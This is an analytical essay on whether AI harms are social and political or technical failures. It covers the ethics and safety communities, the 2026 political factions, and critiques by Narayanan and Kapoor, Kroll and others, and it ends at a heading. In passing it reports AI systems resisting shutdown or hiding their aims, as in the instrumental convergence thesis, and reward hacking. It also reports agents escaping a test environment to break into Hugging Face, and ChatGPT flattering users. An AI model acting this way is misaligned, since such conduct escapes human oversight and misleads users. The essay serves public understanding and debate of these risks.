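# AI Risk as Social and Political Harm or Technical Failure, and the Coalitions Among AI's Critics

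## Two explanations of AI harm and the groups that hold them

Critics of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what causes its harms. Some trace them to the technology itself. In their view, engineers build systems whose behaviour they cannot fully specify or predict, and the systems do things nobody wanted. Others trace the harms to the companies, governments and employers that build AI, own it and choose what to use it for. The disagreement began among academics and since 2023 has spread into lobbying, legislation and elections, above all in the United States.

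The harm done to workers who filter AI output shows how the two explanations differ. Companies that sell generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) rely on these workers, some of whom suffer post-traumatic stress. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) counted them among the people AI was already hurting. An engineer might ask why the system produces such disturbing material and what change to its training would stop it. A union organiser might ask who decided to sell a product that depends on this work, and on what terms the workers do it. Better training might reduce the number of people who have to look at the worst output, but it would not settle what the company owes to those who still do.

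The engineer's question fits a *technical-failure framing*, in which AI harm arises mainly because a system does not do what its designers intended. The organiser's fits a *social and political framing*, in which harm arises mainly from who builds, owns, deploys and profits from a system, and under what rules. The difference is clearest when a system works as intended. Gebru and colleagues, for example, mention immigrants who face "digital border walls". If a border surveillance system tracks people as its designers intended, engineers have nothing to repair, and any harm to those people comes from the government's decision to track them. Conversely, a company with good motives could still lose control of a system it did not understand.

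Some researchers decline to choose between the two explanations and describe AI as *sociotechnical*. They treat the people, organisations and rules around a machine as part of the system that succeeds or fails. On this view, the filtering workers are part of the product, and their injuries count as a fault in its design.

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, define it as the degree to which a system does what "we" want, and add that people dispute what that is. Someone's stated wishes, real interests and actual choices can conflict. Combining many people's preferences into one also raises mathematical difficulties, and people who have always had little may have learned not to ask for more. Bristow and colleagues also think the word can serve as a euphemism, because it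 seems mild for what happens when biased software turns down a job applicant.

*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. According to Bristow and colleagues, ethics researchers also apply "existential" to dangers that threaten the existence of particular people or communities.

### Where the two research fields came from

The technical-failure framing is most common in AI safety, the research field and movement concerned with severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Its early theorists worked outside mainstream computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, wrote about the dangers of machine goals through the 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gathered the arguments in *Superintelligence* (2014), named for a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental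 work.

Häggström (2024), a mathematician who sympathizes mostly with the safety side, sets out the argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Engineers can in principle build a machine far better than humans at the mental skills needed to take over the world, and they may do so fairly soon. Unless they take great care over its goals, the argument goes, the machine may end up with very different ones and put them ahead of human welfare.

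Two theses support the claim about goals. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine might care only about making paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any final goal gives a machine reason to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping its final goal unchanged. Bostrom added that such a machine would have reason to hide its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, which would make earlier tests unreliable.

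The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a machine clever enough for all this could also work out that killing people for the sake of paperclips is wrong. Häggström replies that they confuse facts with values, since the machine need not share the values by which humans condemn the killing. He concedes that nobody has strictly proved the claim about goals, but thinks the support for it is strong enough that ignoring it would be foolish. The argument does not depend on who owns the machine, so a charity and an arms manufacturer would face the same difficulty. People who start from ownership will see that as a large omission.

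In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, turned these worries into an engineering agenda. The paper dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or disable its own vision if its reward depended on finding no mess. Such problems could arise without a superintelligence, so machine-learning researchers with no interest in Bostrom's scenarios could work on them. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, an AI company that now has a large part in the politics of AI risk.

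AI ethics is the research field concerned with fairness, accountability and the present effects of AI on people and groups. Bristow and colleagues trace it to other roots, which are work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the academic study of how societies and their technologies shape each other. Two regular conferences in the field began in 2018, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, originally called FAT*) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

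At the first FAT* meeting, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. This is a technical failure, since the makers wanted accurate results, but it also raises questions about whose faces the makers had thought to test and who would be harmed by the errors when customers used the software.

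The fields also tend to weigh harms differently. Bristow and colleagues describe safety research as expressing mainly utilitarian values, since it aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics research gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Until shortly before then, he had assumed that the names of the two fields were more or less synonyms. Häggström quotes him telling an audience later that year that the two communities "despise each other".

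### Three public statements in 2023

The quarrel became public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The letter, which more than 30,000 people eventually signed, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It cited an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control.

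That is a technical diagnosis, though the letter was broader than its reputation. It asked, in a single list of questions, whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether we should risk losing control of civilisation. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, legal liability for harm and a way to mark synthetic media. The first work in its notes was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the harms of large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

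They were unhappy with the citation. Mitchell, who had earlier overseen ethical AI research at Google, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and served the priorities of the institute's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

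On 31 March the four published a joint reply. They agreed with the letter that people should be able to tell synthetic media from real media, which they had proposed in 2021, and that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions of this size. But they rejected its account of the problem, writing that its signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They called longtermism, the ethical view that puts great weight on the far future, a dangerous ideology. They also rejected the idea that the race between laboratories was inevitable, calling it "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive". They wrote that regulators should make companies document and disclose their training data and model designs, and that the people whom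 AI affects most should have a say, including gig workers and artists whose work the companies had used.

The reply states the social and political framing concisely in one sentence: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." The four also described powerful digital minds as imaginary. They were judging the models of early 2023, and AI has advanced very far since. Their point about accountability does not depend on that judgement, because highly capable systems also have builders.

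On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories that day. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the text is short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and brevity might make it easier.

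Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that the leaders of the biggest companies selling AI, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had not signed the March pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories of the extinction statement, along with the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The extinction statement committed the companies to nothing in particular, whereas a pause would have stopped their most valuable work.

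Critics, whose arguments Bristow and colleagues collect, said that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful, attracts staff and investors, and lets executives call for regulation of future systems while they avoid rules on the ones they already sell. All of this may be true of the executives whether or not the risk is real. The organisers also took present harms seriously. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks that society also had to grapple with.

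### The factions of 2026

By 2026 the dispute had drawn in investors, unions, parents' groups and both American parties. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts the participants into six factions, and is a useful guide if read with Kate Gage's own involvement in progressive politics in mind. Gage directs the Higher Ground Institute, which helps progressive organisations take up new technology. The Burnes Center's *Leveraging AI to Promote Fair Elections* also lists Gage as a founding partner of The Movement Cooperative, which supplies data and technology to more than 600 political and civic groups.

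Gage's Tech Right includes the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its members expect abundance from AI, think regulation protects established firms and helps China, and want preemption, a single federal law that overrides or forbids state AI laws. The AI Safety faction, which gets much of its money from Anthropic, believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading laboratories need binding rules now. AI Populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Gage finds them among tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. These three factions spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

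The others did not. AI Ethics, in Gage's account, has influence without campaign money. Pragmatists work on the text of bills. MAGA Populists, who take their name from Donald Trump's slogan, appear in the guide mainly as voters who turned against data centres, the large computing sites that run AI. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes their worries: the displacement of American workers, vast power in the hands of a small, unaccountable elite, and damage to families, children and local communities. It is unclear who speaks for them. A group called Humans First says that it represents the MAGA base, but people familiar with the administration told Axios that the group has no influence in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026).

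In *AI Factions*, an earlier edition of the guide, Gage wrote that five of the factions define themselves by their answer to "what is AI?" and only the AI Populists by their answer to "who has power?" This comes close to the contrast between the technical-failure framing and the social and political one, but it is too neat. The conservatives whom The American Conservative describes also ask who has power, and the AI Safety faction, whose diagnosis is the most technical of the six, wants a political remedy: laws that bind companies. People's explanation of the harm does not determine which remedy they favor, which is why people with different explanations can sign the same petition.

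The groups may not mean the same thing by "safety". Gage's glossary gives four senses of the word. In the AI Safety faction it means protection from extinction, and in AI Ethics it means protection from bias and discrimination. MAGA Populists apply it to children, and people on the Tech Right see it as a cover for regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to suit the regulated firms. The confusion is older than the factions. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the term to "election integrity", which everyone supports but each side defines differently. It also reported another version from the industry, Altman's long-held argument that the best way to discover AI's possible misuses was to release it to the public. Bristow and colleagues point out that if "safety" refers only to extinction, being singled out by biased police software would not count as a safety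 problem.

The factions also disagree about what "accountability" means, and this difference matters more in practice. For the AI Safety faction, Gage writes, it means model evaluations, which test what a system can do and how it behaves. For AI Populists it means antitrust cases and subpoenas, which let prosecutors and congressional committees examine a company, its contracts and its executives' email. A firm whose models pass every evaluation could still be a monopoly, and breaking it up would not show whether its models were safe to release. *Artificial Power*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, assumes the second meaning when it argues that nobody can hold the industry to account without confronting the power of its largest firms. "Democratize AI" also has two meanings. At Andreessen and Horowitz's firm it means freely available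 models and light regulation, and among AI Populists it means public ownership and access.

### Why two camps are too few

Many accounts of the dispute still describe two camps, a caricature that Bristow and two colleagues set out in order to challenge. In it, one camp cares about bias, labour and inequality, regards the problems as social and thinks the excitement about AI is hype. The other cares about extinction, regards the problem as technical and believes the hype. The dispute was so heated that the three withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had helped them.

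They mainly object that people's opinions do not divide into these two sets. Someone may expect AI to match human workers soon and worry mainly about who will own it. Someone else may fear loss of control and also think that AI companies have undemocratic power. Both the left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who dismiss it. Open-source developers, security professionals, investors, regulators and people in poorer countries fit neither description. The usual labels are also misleading. Bias will be a problem for decades, so "near-term" is the wrong label for it, and Häggström would drop "long-term" for existential risk because many experts had come to expect the decisive advances in AI within years.

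Bristow and colleagues do find real differences between the two groups, and they treat the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as the most fundamental. Safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control. Ethics researchers, on their account, consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. This disagreement leads to disputes about urgency, money and good faith. More surprisingly, ethics researchers work on social problems, which are harder to solve, yet think developers are able to address them and responsible for doing so. Safety researchers doubt that developers will solve the technical problems they study, even though such problems are within developers' abilities. This account is an interpretation of the literature by three scholars who want the sides to cooperate, and it does not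 measure how far apart the researchers are.

Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, counted three factions in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. Häggström adds the accelerationists, whose main fear is that excessive caution will delay AI's benefits, to the ethics and safety researchers, and shows that any two of these groups can side against the third. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, the ethics researcher Melanie Mitchell and the accelerationist Yann LeCun argued together that AI posed no existential risk, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Häggström would rather see ethics and safety researchers unite against the accelerationists. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the safety movement, groups the safety researchers with the accelerationists, arguing that both movements grew from the same futurist ideas and ultimately want superintelligence.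 Häggström rejects most of Torres's case but allows that some facts fit it, since the heads of the three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction and kept racing.

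## The argument that AI harms are mainly social and political

When Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023 that accountability lies with the builders of AI and not with the artifacts, they stated a conclusion. Critics have since supplied an argument for it, although no single writer sets out the whole. It has four premises:

1. A system can work as designed and still do harm, because the design serves its owner.
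2. Whether a model is safe depends on how people use it, so safety is not a property of the model alone.
3. Control of computing power, data and markets decides who bears the harm.
4. Past disasters in complex systems came from organisations and their incentives more than from faulty components.

The critics behind these premises conclude that AI's harms are mainly social and political, but they agree on little else. The AI Now Institute wants to confront the largest technology companies, whereas Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who developed the point about use, are wary of government limits on what those companies may release.

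### Systems that work as designed

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe a machine-learning model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. The model used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill the patient was. Because of inequalities in American society, Black patients spend far less on health care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The model had no bug; its developers had designed it to use costs.

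This case supports only part of the premise. The developers wanted to find the patients in greatest need, and they had worried about bias. Kroll and colleagues attribute the developers' mistake to a failure to perceive a risk rather than to self-interest. The model met its specification but did not do what its designers intended, which counts as a technical failure under the technical framing. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it serves its intended purpose.

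*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes misalignment as a system doing what its designers built it to do, or what its users commanded, when the design or command did not match what they meant. AI safety researchers worry about the same gap, and Bostrom's paperclip machine also works as designed. A case that separates the social explanation from the technical one would need a system that does what its owner wants and harms somebody else.

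Social media feeds may do harm even when they work as designed, which is to keep people scrolling. Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, testified that the company systematically ignored its own researchers when they found that Instagram's engagement algorithm had significant effects on the mental health of teenage girls. Narayanan and Kapoor caution, however, that research on the harms of social media remains inconclusive and contested, and that it is much harder to trace a social ill to a feed than an injury to a car. The AI Now Institute argues that software for managing employees makes their jobs unstable and unsafe while the gains go to the company, and that AI in immigration enforcement helps officials violate people's rights.

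These examples are enough to support the premise, which is only that a working system can do harm. None of these critics has counted how many of AI's harms come from systems that served their owners well and how many come from systems that failed everyone.

### Models and the uses people make of them

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, start with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline. The malicious content is on the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions that someone planning a biological attack would ask are about ordinary biology. Propaganda is even harder to block, because true but misleading material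 can do far more damage than falsehood (50 times as much in research on vaccine hesitancy). A propagandist could ask an honest model for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They still see red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, as a useful way to learn what criminals will soon be able to do. They write that it is not worth testing whether somebody can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want outsiders to lead this work, since a developer that showed its own model could be used for hacking would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a tool.

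The claim is narrower than the essay's title suggests, because it is mostly about misuse. The two think it applies less strongly to biased output, accidents and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the user's purpose. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as well, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether anyone consented.

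Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements either way do not help. The disagreement is small, since Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on models useless. The premise that safety is not a property of the model alone is much easier to defend than the claim that the model does not matter.

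Safety engineers divide the work in a similar way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" safety to mean the assessment of a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns the model whatever its application, including whether it could produce instructions for a bomb or evade human control. The argument from phishing fits evading human control less well. Whether an email is harmful depends on who sends it, but a model that could escape its operators would be dangerous in many settings.

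*AI as Normal Technology* addresses that difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They think people should treat it as a powerful tool whose effects depend on institutions, not as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They argue that the main defence against misaligned AI is also downstream, in secure infrastructure and in the financial controls and safety rules that already surround important decisions. In their view, an organisation would not hand such decisions to a system that had not proved reliable in smaller ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. A system might behave well in tests and badly later, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers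 can study by examining the model's internals.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. Early in 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurement resolved the question. Nuclear war is not a speculative risk in this sense, because more observation would probably not remove the uncertainty.

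Narayanan and Kapoor then list the harms they think deserve more attention, including discrimination, job losses, worse working conditions, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. These arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. Their claim that these risks are far more important than the catastrophic ones depends on AI being normal technology. Someone who expects an uncontrollable superintelligence can therefore accept everything they say about phishing and still reject their ranking of the risks.

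The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress to superintelligence, attacks that condition in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes, among other things, that people can safely set speculative risks aside and that control without alignment is enough. Control here means keeping a system within limits from outside, whatever its goals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor made a stronger claim for such control, writing that it did not seem particularly hard and would need no scientific breakthrough. They added that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. In a note, they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI systems learned to improve their own design (recursive self-improvement).

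Kapoor and Narayanan have since refined their position. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, concluded that AI's effects on jobs so far were normal but its dangers were not. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replied that they had always had two arguments. They expect AI to affect employment slowly because companies take a long time to reorganise their work. Attackers do not have to wait for anyone to reorganise, so in their view the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared. In July Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference that the framework was correct unless and until some discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurred, and that people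 should take that possibility seriously.

Some social critics dislike the "normal technology" framework for other reasons. Watters (2026) rejected the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education. A person can believe AI's harms are political without believing AI is just another technology.

### Control of computing power, data and markets

The AI Now Institute begins its account of concentrated power around 2012, when researchers found that more data and computing power made existing algorithms much better. The companies that already had both quickly hired the people who could use them. Their laboratories came to dominate the main research conferences, and the field began to treat scale as a measure of progress. In 2023 several newcomers seemed likely to displace these companies, but two years later the institute found much the same firms in charge, with OpenAI relying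 on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google. The institute therefore thinks the useful question about ChatGPT is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether the product is any good.

The institute connects ownership to harm by looking at who uses AI on whom, and writes that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Banks, employers, police forces and welfare offices use AI to judge people, who often do not know this, cannot find out how the system reached its answer and cannot opt out or appeal. When the system makes a mistake, the person loses a job or a benefit while the organisation saves money.

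The second half of this account is more convincing than the connection between the halves. An employer can reject applicants unfairly using software bought from a small firm, without owning a data centre. The institute itself says that older automated systems in banking, hiring and criminal justice followed the same pattern, and many of those needed little computing power. An employer's power over applicants is a better explanation of who bears that harm than Microsoft's power over the market. Concentration matters more for other things, such as what kinds of AI the companies develop, how much electricity they demand and whether governments dare to regulate them.

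The institute also goes beyond its evidence when it says that AI is "consistently" deployed in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse. Its report is a call to action and mostly records harms. Such a record can show that the harms are real and fall on people with little power, but it would look much the same whether nearly all uses of AI were harmful or only a minority.

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of the concern. They imagine one company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device, so that a single fault destroys data everywhere, and they consider the concentration a bigger problem than the accident. They propose spreading AI more widely, partly by letting developers publish their models for anyone to use. They admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, while keeping AI in a few hands to prevent that would increase the power of the companies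 that control it.

### What past disasters show

The title of *Unsafe at any AUC* alludes to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on a car industry that blamed crashes on drivers. AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model classifies things. Kroll and colleagues work in the tradition of systems safety, whose engineers trace accidents to the interaction of machines, people, organisations and incentives. They draw lessons from past disasters.

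| Disaster | What happened, in Kroll and colleagues' account | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger space shuttle, 1986 | Engineers warned against launching in the cold, but pressures at NASA and a contractor prevailed | Organisations get used to warning signs, and dissenters need real influence over decisions |
| Three Mile Island nuclear plant | Knowledge about the state of maintenance was in fragments | People underestimate a risk when nobody sees all of it |
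| Therac-25 radiation machine, 1980s | Operators and regulators trusted the design and discounted incidents | Confidence in a design can hide the evidence against it |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | New financial technology gave people a reason and a way to hide risk | Organisations fail to see risks that somebody gains by concealing |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed safety work on a new subsystem, and pilots did not learn of key differences | Commercial incentives can override safety |
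| USS Scorpion submarine | The Navy cut safety-critical work from an overhaul to get the vessel back into service | Organisations in a hurry take the time from safety |
| Chernobyl nuclear plant, 1986 | Soviet leaders demanded speed, and a safety test slipped into the night so that factories could meet their quotas | Haste hides hazards, and parts that work as expected can still combine into a disaster |
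| Silicon Valley Bank | An internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and its risk staff changed the model's assumptions | A firm that rejects bad news cannot act on it |
| Uber self-driving car, 2018 | The software failed to recognise a person with a bicycle, and prosecutors charged the safety driver | Blame falls on the nearest human, who may have had little real control |
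| Air France flight 447 | The pilots took the blame for a crash that arose from the way they and the automation interacted | Certifying the machine does not certify how people will work with it |

Kroll and colleagues find the same habits in AI companies, which talk of a race, reward staff for releasing products and give safety reviewers no veto. The companies mistake good benchmark scores for safety. They also rely on a "human in the loop" to catch errors, so when a medical chatbot recommends the wrong drug, the nurse who failed to notice gets the blame.

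These parallels are a good reason to inspect how AI companies make decisions. They do not show that organisations cause disasters *more* than components do, and systems safety gives some reason to doubt that anyone could show this. In that tradition, an accident often has no single root cause, because several factors combine and none would have been enough alone. The shuttle disaster required both a rubber seal that failed in the cold and managers who launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues accordingly say that AI safety is "just as" social and organisational as safety in older industries, and they do not dismiss technical work.

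The cases are also a selective sample, because all of them are disasters or scandals. Many organisations are hurried, secretive and hungry for profit without causing either. To find out how dangerous these habits are, researchers would need to compare the companies that caused disasters with others that had the same habits but avoided them. Kroll and colleagues describe their list as illustrative and make no such comparison.

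### Three meanings of "mainly"

The claim that AI's harms are "mainly" social and political could mean that social and political factors are the largest share of the causes, that laws, markets and institutions are the best place to intervene, or that people and organisations are responsible. People arguing about AI often switch between these meanings without saying so, but evidence for one does not establish the others.

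With phishing, the cause of the harm, the best place to intervene and the party who should bear responsibility are all different. The cause is largely a criminal who wants money. Narayanan and Kapoor say the best place to intervene is in the email filter and the browser, which are technical defences outside the model. They think AI developers should bear some of the cost of misuse because developers profit from the beneficial uses, but they know of no legal tool that would make developers pay.

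The cause of a harm is a poor guide to its remedy. In the health-care case, inequality explains why Black patients had lower costs, but the developers could have improved the model without ending inequality, by choosing a better measure of illness. Technical failures can likewise have political remedies. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation as industries in which companies competed by cutting corners on safety. Machines failed in some of those industries, and the remedy was regulation that held companies accountable for poor safety through inspections, standards and liability.

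The idea that one kind of cause accounts for the largest share of AI harms is doubtful. If a harm requires both faulty software and a hasty launch, removing either prevents it, and there is no sensible way to assign 60 per cent of it to the launch. We could count the harms that a better law would have prevented and those that a better model would have prevented, but many would appear in both totals. Comparing the totals would also require deciding how to weigh a thousand unfair rejections by an employer against a small chance of a catastrophe.

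Responsibility is the easiest of the three to establish, and people who see the danger as technical often accept it. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post from a forum for safety researchers, objects to calling an AI catastrophe an "accident" because the word absolves developers and deployers who should have known better, however good their intentions. The post adds that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom feature teams that race one another and talk themselves into cutting corners. So a person can think that a machine with the wrong goals would directly cause a disaster and still blame the company that built it. Gebru and colleagues were right to insist on the builders' accountability, but holding builders accountable leaves open whether they know how to make their systems safe.

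### Behaviour that nobody chose

The argument is hardest to apply to systems that do things no owner or user wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* reports that some commentators described the event as an early outbreak of autonomous machine civilisation, while sceptics in the security profession saw an ordinary failure by the people who had set up the test.

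If the sceptics are right, OpenAI was responsible for the break-in. It could be responsible even if nobody at the company chose the break-in and the agents' behaviour helped cause it. A company that fails to contain its agents is to blame for the harm that follows, but it still matters a good deal how dangerous the agents are.

The incident also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They expected organisations to discover bad behaviour in low-stakes tests and correct it before it could do much damage, but in this case the damage began during a test. They could reply that giving agents any route to the outside world amounts to deployment, and that ordinary security would have contained the agents. That is a fair reply, but it means the critical moment occurs in the laboratory, where customers, regulators and courts have the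 least influence and the company's knowledge of its own model matters most.

Kroll and colleagues argue that unexpected behaviour in a complex, poorly understood system is not evidence of a new kind of capability, and they would probably say the same of surprising behaviour in AI agents. They point out that conventional software has always surprised its makers, and that a faulty update to one security product stopped a large fraction of the world's computers. But a faulty update does not look for a way around the people trying to fix it. To learn whether AI agents do, and how well, researchers have to study the agents rather than NASA's management. Kroll and colleagues leave this question open because they reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI as a disaster in itself.

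### Remedies that are hard to carry out

A company can run a benchmark right away, but it is less clear what it should do about its culture, or what a legislature should do about power. Kroll and colleagues concede part of this objection. They warn, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, that engineers tend to treat culture as an operating system they can install. An official critic changes little if colleagues regard the criticism as a formality, and documents meant to expose risks can become an expensive ritual. Kroll and colleagues also recognise that technical fixes are popular because they are easy to quantify.

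Their best answer is a practice that technology companies already use. In site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have. If a team exceeds this "error budget", it delays new features until the service is stable. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but the process discourages this and requires them to examine afterwards what went wrong. This organisational remedy works because managers commit themselves to a numerical limit before they know which launch they will have to postpone, and because an outage costs the company money. When the harm falls on somebody else, the company has less reason to keep to the limit, and Kroll and colleagues think regulation has to pressure it to do so.

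Kapoor and Narayanan list ways for governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders better. Schools, hospitals and power grids could get help to find weaknesses in their computers and pay outsiders who report them. These proposals are specific enough to budget for. But they require legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is not good at any of this. In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the argument support.

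The states have done more, but their thinking is often vague too. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the risks mentioned in reports from 18 state committees on AI with a catalogue drawn from academic research. The committees gave more attention to benefits than to risks. They discussed risks briefly and one at a time, and often left out how a system would interact with the institution using it. This suggests that many officials have not yet taken up the sociotechnical view.

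Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. In 2024 they had acknowledged that defences outside the model impose a great cost on the rest of society, which has to adapt to what the companies release. A hospital that hires security staff because AI has given attackers better tools is paying to manage a risk created by another company's product. From the AI Now Institute's point of view, shifting costs in this way is the problem. The social argument includes both the claim that safety depends on how AI is used and the claim that powerful companies push harm onto others, but the two claims can support opposite policies.

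### Systems that do not work

Many of the AI systems that social critics complain about fail at their task. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, makes this case. The AI Now Institute cites the paper to support its statement that AI often fails at even basic tasks in real-life settings. The institute's own examples include MyCity, on which New York spent millions of public dollars for no tangible benefit.

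This technical point fits badly with the premise that harm comes from systems working as designed. When faulty software wrongly accuses someone of fraud, the agency using it would presumably also like to avoid the error. If most harmful systems were of this kind, better engineering would prevent much of the harm, and the technical-failure framing would describe it well.

Social critics can answer that politics explains why people keep using a system that does not work. Officials buy the system, but its mistakes harm other people, who cannot send it back. Kroll and colleagues draw a parallel with pulse oximeters, medical devices that measure blood oxygen through the skin. Most are far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and American regulators did not issue a formal alert until 2021. The flaw was technical, but how long it lasted depended on whose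 injuries the people in charge considered tolerable.

This answer explains why the failures persist better than it explains how they began. It also suggests requiring sellers to prove that a product works on the people it will be used to judge before an agency may buy it, a remedy that does not depend on any theory of power. This requirement will screen out fewer products as AI improves, and a system that correctly identified every undocumented immigrant would pass. Models have already become much more capable than the systems the AI Now Institute was describing, which dated from 2025 and earlier.

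## Two cases explained both ways

Two well-documented cases help test the argument that AI's harms are mainly social and political. One is a Dutch benefits scandal in which a risk-scoring system helped enforce a harsh anti-fraud policy. The other is an update that made ChatGPT flatter users until OpenAI withdrew the update. Politics explains the first more easily and engineering the second, but neither fully explains either case.

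### How the Dutch tax office came to accuse parents of fraud

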